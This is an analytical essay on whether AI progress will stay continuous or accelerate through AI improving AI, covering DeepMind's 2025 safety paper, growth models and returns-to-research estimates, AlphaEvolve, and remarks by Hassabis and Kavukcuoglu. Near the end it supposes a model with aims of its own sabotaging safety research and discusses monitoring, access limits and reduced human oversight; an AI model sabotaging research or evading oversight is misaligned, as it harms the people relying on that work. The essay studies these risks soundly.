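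Labs were also beginning to use far more computation while a model answers, so that it can reason or try several solutions. Shah and colleagues cite older evidence that performance improves smoothly with this computation too. Jones found in a 2021 study of AlphaZero-style programs that more search during play could make up for less training at a predictable rate, without changing the standard of play.

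In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah described another measurement, which he had worked on with the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, so that models from 2020 and 2025 can appear on the same graph even though no single test suits both. The method doesn't use release dates, but when the researchers plotted the results against them, they got something close to a straight line. Shah agreed that the scale has all the faults of the underlying benchmarks. For example, it slightly underrates Anthropic's models, which he thinks are less tailored to the tests. The straight line is also only indirect evidence of continuity relative to inputs, and it counts as evidence because training computation grew at a fairly constant rate during those years.

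### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Performance on individual tasks is much less predictable than average performance. On some tasks, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then do well. Wei and colleagues (2022) called these abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

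Such leaps would be a problem for the plan if they were large and common. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found that on most of the reported tasks the gain was no more than 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 per cent, and describe two. GPT-3 did so on a set of school-style arithmetic problems. GPT-4 did so on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest for tasks that are unusually hard for large models, which asks whether a bet was a good decision regardless of how it turned out. In both cases the newer model had used around ten times as much training computation as the older one, or more. Developers rarely increase computation that much at once, and smooth progress can look like a sudden jump when it is measured at only a few widely spaced points. Ruan and colleagues re-examined some of Wei's examples with their own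 method and could predict them accurately.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) offered a more basic explanation, which is that the scoring creates many of the leaps. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. A test that accepts only a perfect answer gives it a score of

p¹⁰

When p is 50 per cent, the score is 0.1 per cent. The score rises to 11 per cent when p is 80 per cent, 35 per cent when p is 90 per cent, and 90 per cent when p is 99 per cent. The model's accuracy on each token improves steadily, but its test score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A test that gave credit for partly correct answers would show the steady improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the apparent emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, came from tests scored by exact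 match or multiple choice.

Multiple-choice questions distort scores in another way, which Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. A model that gives the right answer a 40 per cent probability gets the question right if it divides the rest evenly among three wrong answers, but gets it wrong if it gives one of them 45 per cent. Its score can therefore change even if the probability it gives the right answer stays the same.

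Shah and colleagues doubt that this is enough to support their assumption. People usually care about the harsh, all-or-nothing score, such as whether a program passes its tests, and nobody has a good partial measure for that. Researchers also tend to find the gentle measure only after they have seen the leap, so it may reflect hindsight. Running a model many times on each task can help, because an ability that works once in a thousand attempts will show up before it becomes reliable. But this only works for tasks that present models can sometimes do.

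The 2025 safety paper tolerates fairly large leaps on the grounds that dangerous plans need reliable performance throughout, but that same requirement may well mean that a small gain in skill makes long plans dependable. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the plan in about 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent it succeeds in 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds in 90 per cent. A system that can recover from its mistakes will do better, but its success rate may still rise sharply. How sudden the rise would be relative to inputs depends on how much extra computation and research it takes to cut the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, which the benchmark studies don't show. Approximate continuity may still be right if the cut takes many generations of models. A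 lab that tracks the error rate at each step would get more warning than one that counts completed plans.

### Thresholds and new techniques

Future AI might differ from today's in some way that makes jumps more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that feedback loops and single insights could make intelligence grow explosively. Shah and colleagues agree that feedback could greatly speed up progress over time and that insights will matter, but they don't expect either to cause leaps in capability relative to inputs.

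They take threshold effects most seriously. Many abilities may become usable at once when reasoning reaches a certain level of coherence. Something similar happened with chain of thought, which helped only once models had passed a certain size. But that was the size at which reasoning in steps overtook answering directly, and performance with chain of thought had been rising smoothly all along, at least on average across tasks. They conclude that crossing thresholds will probably have little effect, since other technologies also have thresholds and still seldom make large jumps.

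That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their point about bottlenecks. A sudden gain in one ability changes little if an AI still lacks several others that a task requires, but it makes the whole task possible if that ability was the only one missing. A narrow improvement could therefore have broad effects late in development, when models can already do nearly everything else. The lab can guard against this by tracking which abilities are still missing for each kind of harm.

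Another caveat in the paper concerns elicitation, the methods researchers use to get a model to show what it can do. Most studies of emergence vary only the size of the model and keep the prompts and tools the same. Better tools or a little extra training can add a lot of ability for very little computation, so progress might look more uneven if the studies included them. This is manageable inside a lab because staff choose when to adopt a new technique and can test the model again before doing so.

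A technique discovered outside the lab is more dangerous. If it works through ordinary access to a model the company has already released, many users could gain an ability that the company has never tested for safety, even though the model has not changed and almost nothing has been spent on improving it. Shah and colleagues call this "potentially destabilizing". They still judge the evidence for approximate continuity to be "relatively robust", but advise caution because no theory rules out large jumps.

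## The 2025 safety paper: AI that speeds up its own development

Approximate continuity does not limit how fast the inputs to AI may grow. The safety plan covers the speed of that growth in another assumption, in which Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will begin improving AI in a loop that keeps speeding up progress.

Shah and colleagues think this loop is plausible enough to be "a serious factor in our planning", but they do not predict it or give it a probability. Fairly weak evidence can justify planning for it, because preparing for acceleration that never comes wastes some effort, while being taken by surprise may leave a lab with weeks for safety work it had expected to spread over years.

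The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1959. He wrote that once people had built a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. But AI research also keeps getting harder, so an explosion may not follow. Shah and colleagues call the two possible outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", using definitions from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). In a foom, a given percentage improvement in AI software raises the later output of AI-run research by a larger percentage, and progress accelerates. In a fizzle, it raises that output by a smaller percentage, and progress slows.

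### The growth model

Shah and colleagues use a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how ideas accumulate. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing, and let I be research effort. Then

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

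When people do the research, progress stays steady only if their effort keeps growing. In the long run, each doubling of effort produces λ/β doublings of efficiency. Economists call this ratio r, the returns to research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computing c. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I = cA. Substituting this into the formula gives

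(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · (cA)^λ = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

and multiplying both sides by A gives

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

If γ is 1, efficiency grows exponentially, at a constant rate. If γ is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls. Since γ is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, the dividing line between foom and fizzle is r = 1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies what the researchers can do by 2^λ and makes the next idea 2^β times harder to find, and r is above 1 when the first effect is larger.

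For a worked example, set β = 1, so that γ equals r, and start with A = 1 and a growth rate of 1 per year. The first doubling then takes

(2^(1−r) − 1) / (1 − r) years

and each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 0.83 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 0.74 years | 0.69 years | 0.65 years |
| Second doubling | 0.83 years | 0.69 years | 0.56 years |
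| Tenth doubling | 2.1 years | 0.69 years | 0.19 years |
| All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 13.2 years | 6.9 years | 3.75 years |
| After that | ever slower growth | steady growth | infinite at year 5 |

After one year, efficiency has risen 2.5-fold at r = 0.83 and 3.1-fold at r = 1.2, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After four years, it has risen 21-fold at r = 0.83 and about 3,000-fold at r = 1.2.

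The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's tokens could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues say the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's models.

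In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field literally believes predictions of infinite growth, such as efficiency becoming infinite in year 5, and treats them as a sign that some other limit must take over first. One limit is the time each round of improvement takes. Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless that time shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each round. In the example with r = 1.2, the eighth doubling begins a little over three years in and has to take less than three months, which is about as long as a large training run takes now. A lab could keep improving a model between training runs, but not arbitrarily fast.

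Ord also notes that the model leaves out improvements in intelligence. If A measures efficiency, the number of AI researchers explodes, but they are no more intelligent than before. He suggests reading the result as a lower bound, because a lab could also use its AI researchers to build more intelligent ones.

### Estimates of r

The best data on software come from chess. Records for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, show how strong each version was and how many tests its developers ran each day from 2013 to 2024. Erdil and colleagues calculated how much less computing each version needed to play equally well and compared this with the number of tests. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That points to a fizzle, but if the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a one in eight chance that r is above 1.

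The fizzle would be very slow. In the worked example β was 1, but in chess the gap between λ and β is only 0.08, so the growth rate would not halve until efficiency had doubled about twelve times, roughly a 4,000-fold gain. The chess estimate also measures effort by the number of tests run, and tests use computing power, so replacing the programmers with millions of AI systems would not by itself let the project run more tests.

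For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each, the average speed of progress over periods of 4 to 21 years. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in computer vision and every 11 months in reinforcement learning. It doubled every two years in SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and about every six years in linear programming, a method for planning with limited resources. They measured effort by counting the researchers who had published on each subject, so the results depend on who counts as working in a field. The median estimate of r was above 1 for all four. Shah and colleagues report that these results are not statistically significant, though Erdil and colleagues' 90 per cent interval for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1.

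The estimate depends as much on the method as on the data. A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish that is 55 per cent a year divided by 23 per cent, or about 2.4, nearly three times the careful estimate. The shortcut works only when output and effort have both grown steadily for a long time.

Newer estimates are higher. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, use figures by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes a fizzle. Averaging the central values across the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months,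 roughly the current pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress more than twice as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is set to 1 and r stays the same, tenfold progress takes about 23 months instead of 17, so the acceleration still happens, but later.

Chan and colleagues note that r could be lower than these figures because the data come from years when computing grew very fast, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from the extra chips. They also give reasons it could be higher, such as that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, like better tools. Ho and Whitfill themselves argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions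 behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the model itself, because treating research effort as a single number implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research each chip supports on those tasks. If only capability improves, the same AI labour is spread over more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up the project. Progress accelerates only if the returns on both are above 1.

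The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from one input, how fast efficiency is now improving. The share of simulations with an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. This model does not require AI to take over all of the research, so it applies sooner than the one in the safety paper.

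These studies support the word "plausible" better than the evidence Shah and colleagues had in 2025, but they don't support "likely", because most of the ranges extend well below 1 even though the central estimates are near or above it.

### Economists and AI researchers

Shah and colleagues also looked at forecasts of economic growth, on which economists disagree widely. William Nordhaus concluded that growth of 20 per cent a year was at least a century away. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add no more than 0.9 per cent to American GDP over ten years. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think AI is more likely than not to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Tom Davidson's median estimate is that it will take three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work to AI that can do nearly all of it.

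Much of the disagreement is about whether machines can replace people throughout the economy. If they can, the extra output pays for more machines, which produce more output. If some tasks still need people, those tasks limit how fast total output can grow.

GDP forecasts are a weak guide to the software loop, though, because the loop needs AI to be good only at AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at coding and mathematics, while most of the economy barely changes. So Acemoglu could be right about GDP even if AI greatly speeds up its own development.

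One of the optimistic forecasts Shah and colleagues cite comes from *GATE* (2025), a model by Ege Erdil and others in which world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year by 2045. *GATE* takes its value of r for software, 1.25, from Erdil and colleagues' 2024 study, so it is not separate evidence that r is above 1.

Many AI researchers take the idea seriously. In surveys since 2016, most respondents have said there is an about even or better chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at every task. When a survey asked about explosive growth within two years, the median answer was 20 per cent. These are opinions about a distant situation, and forecasts in the same surveys of when it will arrive have shifted sharply.

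### Experiments need computing, and computing grows

Shah and colleagues name two simplifications in their model. Treating research as pure thought makes acceleration look easier than it is, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Holding the amount of computing power fixed makes acceleration look harder than it is, because companies keep buying more.

The need for experiments matters less if extra thought can easily replace them. Economists measure how easily it can by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce computing by choosing and designing experiments better, and an explosion still requires r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, an explosion requires r > 1/(1 − s), where s is the weight of experiments in research. If experiments count for half, r must be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.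 If σ is below 1, more thought eventually adds almost nothing, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find over time. In that case human researchers could set one off without any help from AI, which is hard to believe.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from people to chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their estimate was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they instead assumed that labs need experiments nearly as large as their best models, which became more expensive as the models grew, the estimate fell to −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would be useless without more large experiments.

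The two results come from the same 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right. They also had to assume that every lab's research computing was a third of its training computing every year, because they had only one report to rely on. The estimates don't depend on the exact fraction, but they could be badly wrong if it changed over time.

A bottleneck would still leave room for a great deal of acceleration. Forethought, a research organisation, works through a standard formula in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and finds that unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. If computing K and labour L have equal weight, the formula is

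F = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.2

Here σ is 1/(1 − ρ), or about 0.83. If both inputs start at 1, F starts at 1. As L grows without limit, L^ρ falls to zero and F approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32. This ceiling rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but at 30 times today's pace a year of progress would take about 12 days, and a safety team would find that almost as hard to keep up with as an explosion.

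Nobody knows how large the experiments need to be. Chan and colleagues point out that labs can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and that AI researchers might become better at this. But some improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, for example, gives large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small gains when it uses little. If labs stopped increasing the size of their training runs, better algorithms of that kind would eventually stop helping.

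Growth in computing works the other way. Suppose r is below 1, so that the loop fizzles on a fixed stock of chips, but the stock c grows at a steady rate g_c. Efficiency then settles at a growth rate of

g_A = r / (1 − r) · g_c

For r = 0.83 the multiplier is 4.9. If the computing available to AI researchers doubled every two years, their software would double in efficiency about every five months for as long as that continued. Progress would neither accelerate without limit nor die away. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the formula gives an implausible efficiency gain of more than 300-fold a year. The need for experiments, or some other limit left out of the model, would have to slow progress well before it reached that pace.

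### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the gain in research effort from a more capable model, and the gain in capability from better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale that Shah helped develop.

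Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity is about 6.5 on their scale. For the loop to sustain itself, the second must therefore be above 1/6.5, or 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that its models made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit, so the true figure is probably lower. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

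The conclusion depends on their figure for the returns to research, which they obtained by dividing one growth rate by another. For Stockfish, that shortcut gave nearly three times the careful estimate. If the true returns are lower than 1, the threshold is higher than 15 per cent. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If research inputs still triple each year, that would raise the returns to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would already exceed. The returns to research also affected the results of Tadepalli's simulations most, and the labs could supply much better data on these returns than outsiders have.

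Cunningham and colleagues also propose an experiment that would help settle the argument over computing. A lab could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their projects would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might run only briefly. If training a model involved two processes that cost the same and AI could improve only one, making that one free would halve the total cost, but AI could reduce it no further. Cunningham and colleagues call such brief accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where people can easily check the results.

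AI became useful to the people who build it well before the loop could sustain itself, so labs have something to measure on the way. This contradicts Good's prediction that there would be little warning. He thought a thinking machine would be useless until it was nearly good enough to set off the explosion.

### Safety research at the same speed

Shah and colleagues conclude that AI must speed up safety research too, since people working at their old pace could not keep up. They plan to use AI first as an assistant, then for harder research and engineering tasks, and eventually for "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". They expect higher risk during the handover, because people will have to make quick decisions about work they did not do. They therefore want methods that let people efficiently check the results of AI-run safety research.

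The plan starts from the reasonable premise that safety and capabilities researchers do many of the same tasks, such as writing experiment code, creating datasets and building models that score other models' answers. An AI that does these tasks well helps both groups, and Shah and colleagues expect it to speed them up at similar rates for the foreseeable future.

They concede that they cannot predict whether this will last. If AI turns out to help capabilities research much more, they write, developers may have to invest more in applying AI to safety. They leave how to do this to later work, because it depends on what future systems are good at.

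This gap is serious because there is good reason to expect the imbalance. Capabilities research often produces a score that a computer can check, such as the cost of training a model to a given standard, while safety researchers often want to know how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. Suppose AI makes every task ten times faster except human checking, which takes up a fifth of a safety project. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast, while capabilities research that needs no human checking goes ten times as fast.

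Some evidence suggests that AI can do safety research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions than human experts to one safety problem, how a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor. Researchers can score answers to that problem automatically, so the result is only weak evidence that AI can do safety work that is harder to check.

The other difficulty is whether people can trust the AI systems that do the research. A model with aims of its own could sabotage its work, including research on how to make its successor safe. Shah and colleagues hope for bootstrapping, in which each generation of well-behaved AI helps make the next one behave well, and does it better than people could. This depends on the first of the plan's two lines of defence, which is training a model to pursue its developers' aims, so that it tries hard at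 the research. The second, monitoring the model and restricting its access, may stop it from doing serious harm but cannot make it do its best on a problem whose answers are hard to verify. If the training fails without anyone noticing, the effort to speed up safety research with AI fails too.

Some safety measures cannot be sped up much. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. They therefore want governments to consider limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period. Ord's suggestions include monthly speed limits and compulsory pauses when AI reaches particular levels of ability.

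## What Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu say about AI that improves AI

Three months after the safety paper came out, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Hassabis whether a later AGI might be a fairly simple program that kept rewriting itself. Hassabis said that was possible, but he was "not sure it's even desirable", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He associated it with a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for people to respond. He said people still made many of the decisions in systems like DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which was already improving some of the code that trains Gemini.

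By November 2026 Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over the lab, was saying that self-improvement had played a large part in Gemini's recent progress. He also described a loop that included people. DeepMind has described AlphaEvolve in more detail than any other part of that loop.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve improves a population of computer programs by imitating natural selection, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a paper on its use in mathematics. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. In each round, the system picks some of the best programs and has Gemini alter them, using the fast Flash model to try many ideas and the stronger Pro model for better ones. The evaluator scores the new programs, and the system stores them for later rounds.

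The program AlphaEvolve evolves can be the answer to a problem or a program that searches for the answer. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the standard way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method recursively takes 49. AlphaEvolve started from the skeleton of a program that searches for such methods and altered it 15 times. The altered program found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

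Google DeepMind reported gains inside Google when it announced the AlphaEvolve system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and reported more gains a year later in *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain DeepMind reported |
|---|---|
| How Gemini's training code splits up large matrix multiplications | 23 per cent faster at this step, 1 per cent less training time overall |
| Low-level chip instructions for FlashAttention, which computes a transformer's comparisons between tokens | up to 32.5 per cent faster |
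| Scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power recovered |
| An arithmetic circuit in TPUs, Google's own AI chips | fewer bits for the same results |
| Rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory | two days of work instead of months |

Since Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's programs, training Gemini faster eventually benefits AlphaEvolve too. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls it the "clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development".

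The gain from one turn of this loop was small. Better algorithms have historically halved the computation language models need about every eight months, so a 1 per cent saving is worth about three and a half days of ordinary progress. Google would need about 69 such savings every eight months to match that pace from this source alone, and they couldn't all come from the same step. If making one step 23 per cent faster cut training time by 1 per cent, that step took up only about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that speeding it up further could save in total.

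Code that experts have tuned less can improve much more. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, according to Google DeepMind. Google has sold the system more widely since July 2026, so other companies can use it on their own models (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, updated announcement).

People set the goal in all these cases, and this can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. If the evaluator leaves out something the user cares about, the search can find a program that scores well but is useless. A person then has to notice the problem and rewrite the evaluator.

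### What Hassabis thinks AI can't yet do

Hassabis told Fridman that systems like AlphaEvolve are very good at improving something once a person gives them "very specific" instructions, such as finding a faster way to multiply matrices. He said an instruction like "make a better version of yourself" is too vague for them, and compared it to asking for a game as good as Go. He also thought current systems couldn't come up with the architecture of a new program, though he saw no reason why a later system couldn't run the whole process.

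The ability he thinks will be hardest to reproduce is taste, meaning a scientist's judgement about which question to ask. He said a good hypothesis splits the possibilities roughly in two, so that researchers learn something whether it turns out to be true or false. The standard measure of information makes this precise. If a yes-or-no experiment has probability p of coming out "yes", it yields on average

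−p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

An experiment with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit of information. If researchers are already 99 per cent sure of the result, it yields 0.08 bits on average. Picking out one hypothesis from a million could therefore take 20 experiments of the first kind or hundreds of the second. In AI research, where large experiments take up expensive chips for weeks, better taste in choosing experiments would speed up the loop even if the AI wrote no more code. Hassabis doubted that "a kind of naive search on top of a model" would be enough for this.

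Fridman suggested that a long series of small improvements would slow down. Hassabis agreed that this is how it would look if all the improvements were incremental. He said the important question was whether a system could have come up with the transformer in 2017. He thought it wasn't clear that AlphaEvolve could have, and said no system had unequivocally shown it could make leaps like that.

He also said in that conversation that AI might eventually solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, 16 months later. He had counted this as the easier kind of work, but AI did it sooner than his "maybe eventually" suggested, which is a reason to be careful about predicting how long the harder kind will remain beyond AI.

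### Why coding and mathematics come first

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei discussed whether AI could "close the loop", meaning improve itself without a person taking part. Amodei's forecast depended on it. He expected models that were good at coding and AI research to help build the next generation and so speed up model development, and he guessed that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he conceded that AI can't speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and training time.

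Hassabis thought a closed loop was possible, and said he could "definitely" see it working in coding and mathematics, because people or computers can verify the results by running a program's tests or checking a proof. A chemist may have to make a new compound to find out whether its design was right, and a physicist may need to run an experiment. If AGI has to include robotics, as Hassabis thinks it does, hardware is also part of the process and may limit how fast the loop runs.

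Suppose a search has to test 10,000 candidates, one after another. If each test takes ten seconds, as it might for a short program, the search takes 28 hours. If each test takes a day in a laboratory, it takes 27 years. More laboratories would shorten that, but each costs money to build and staff. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on another Hassabis interview, self-improvement also compounds in coding and mathematics but stalls where the AI needs a laboratory.

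Hassabis doesn't think the boundary is fixed. He said that how far engineering and mathematics can go towards solving the natural sciences is a theoretical question. His project here is a "virtual cell", a simulation of a living cell. Biologists could do most of their searching in the simulation and use the laboratory only to confirm the results. He told Fridman that this might make experiments a hundred times faster, and that he would probably start with yeast. The simulation would have to be accurate, though, and only real experiments can establish that.

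AI research falls somewhere between coding and chemistry. It happens on computers, and a lab can often score the results automatically, but the decisive tests are large training runs that take months. Chip design is similar. AlphaEvolve's circuit had to pass automatic checks that it still did the same arithmetic, which is quick compared with making the chip. Even if an AI could design chips instantly, a factory would still need time to make them. In May 2025 DeepMind said the circuit was going into an upcoming TPU. A year later its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described what seems to be the same circuit as part of "our next-generation TPUs".

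### What Kavukcuoglu claimed in November 2026

The *Financial Times* published its interview with Kavukcuoglu on 29 November 2026. The headline, reproduced in Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026), was "Google DeepMind chief says recent leap in AI capabilities is from self-improvement". His claim in the interview seems to have been more moderate. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that he also linked it to the lab's stronger position against its competitors.

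Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that AI systems help researchers design model architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs in the next model. This is a much broader range of work than AlphaEvolve can do, since AlphaEvolve needs a score for everything it does. Designing an architecture is also close to what Hassabis in 2025 thought AI could not do, though helping a researcher with a design is much less than inventing one.

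Kavukcuoglu gave the faster releases as evidence. Google launched four Gemini 4 models, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 13 October and 18 November, an average of one every 12 days. That shows the lab had become quicker at turning research into products. It shows less about the loop, because a large training run takes about three months, so work on the four models must have overlapped, and none could have built the next from scratch. The models are also partly meant for different uses. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) reports that Carbon is for hard problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks, and Neon is between them in ability and cost.

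According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu stopped short of saying that the loop runs on its own. His claim, as reported, also leaves unclear how much of the progress came from AI rather than from extra chips and people, and whether AI's contribution is growing with each generation. "A major factor" could mean a quarter of the gains or three quarters. In October, the lab had published its own measurements, which showed no significant speed-up so far.

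He said Google would keep people overseeing the process so that it doesn't lose control of systems more capable than humans. As 羅 reports it, the commitment is that Google will not withdraw human oversight completely, which would still allow it to withdraw much of it. A researcher who approves every experiment and a manager who reads a weekly summary both oversee the work, but only the researcher is likely to notice a subtle flaw in one experiment. Hassabis expected programmers to check AI-written code with AI tools, perhaps different from the ones that wrote it. The quality of the oversight would depend partly on those tools.

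A later report, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), goes further and says that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. If that is right, the agents may be choosing experiments as well as running them, and so may be exercising some of the judgement that Hassabis calls taste. How much they exercise would depend on how much of the computing power they control and whether people choose the list of experiments first.

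Kavukcuoglu had given his first interview as head of the lab to Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology news site The Information, at an event in San Francisco. The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* lists the topics as Google's AI strategy and when autonomous systems will arrive.

Google also has a financial stake in self-improvement. In August the lab's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called it a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on data centres, Efrati reported in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*. Kavukcuoglu knows far more than outsiders about how his lab works, but Google has told investors to expect self-improvement, which gives it a reason to announce that it is happening.

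### Where the two differ

Hassabis's and Kavukcuoglu's statements are compatible. Hassabis has mostly discussed whether AI can improve AI without people, which he called "an unknown" at Davos. Kavukcuoglu was talking about how much AI helps while people are still involved. AI could be very useful for improving AI even if the process always needs people.

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu do seem to give different reasons for keeping people involved. In July 2025, Hassabis said the systems needed people because they weren't good enough to do the whole job, a reason that disappears as they improve. Kavukcuoglu, as reported, presented human oversight as something Google will keep even when the systems are better than people. That policy will last only as long as Google accepts the delay it causes, and the delay will be large if human checks become the slowest step. Hassabis described the pressure on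 labs at Stanford in May 2026. According to the transcript published by McDowell, he called their competition a "prisoners' dilemma", in which a lab that takes more time to make a model safe loses ground to one that doesn't.

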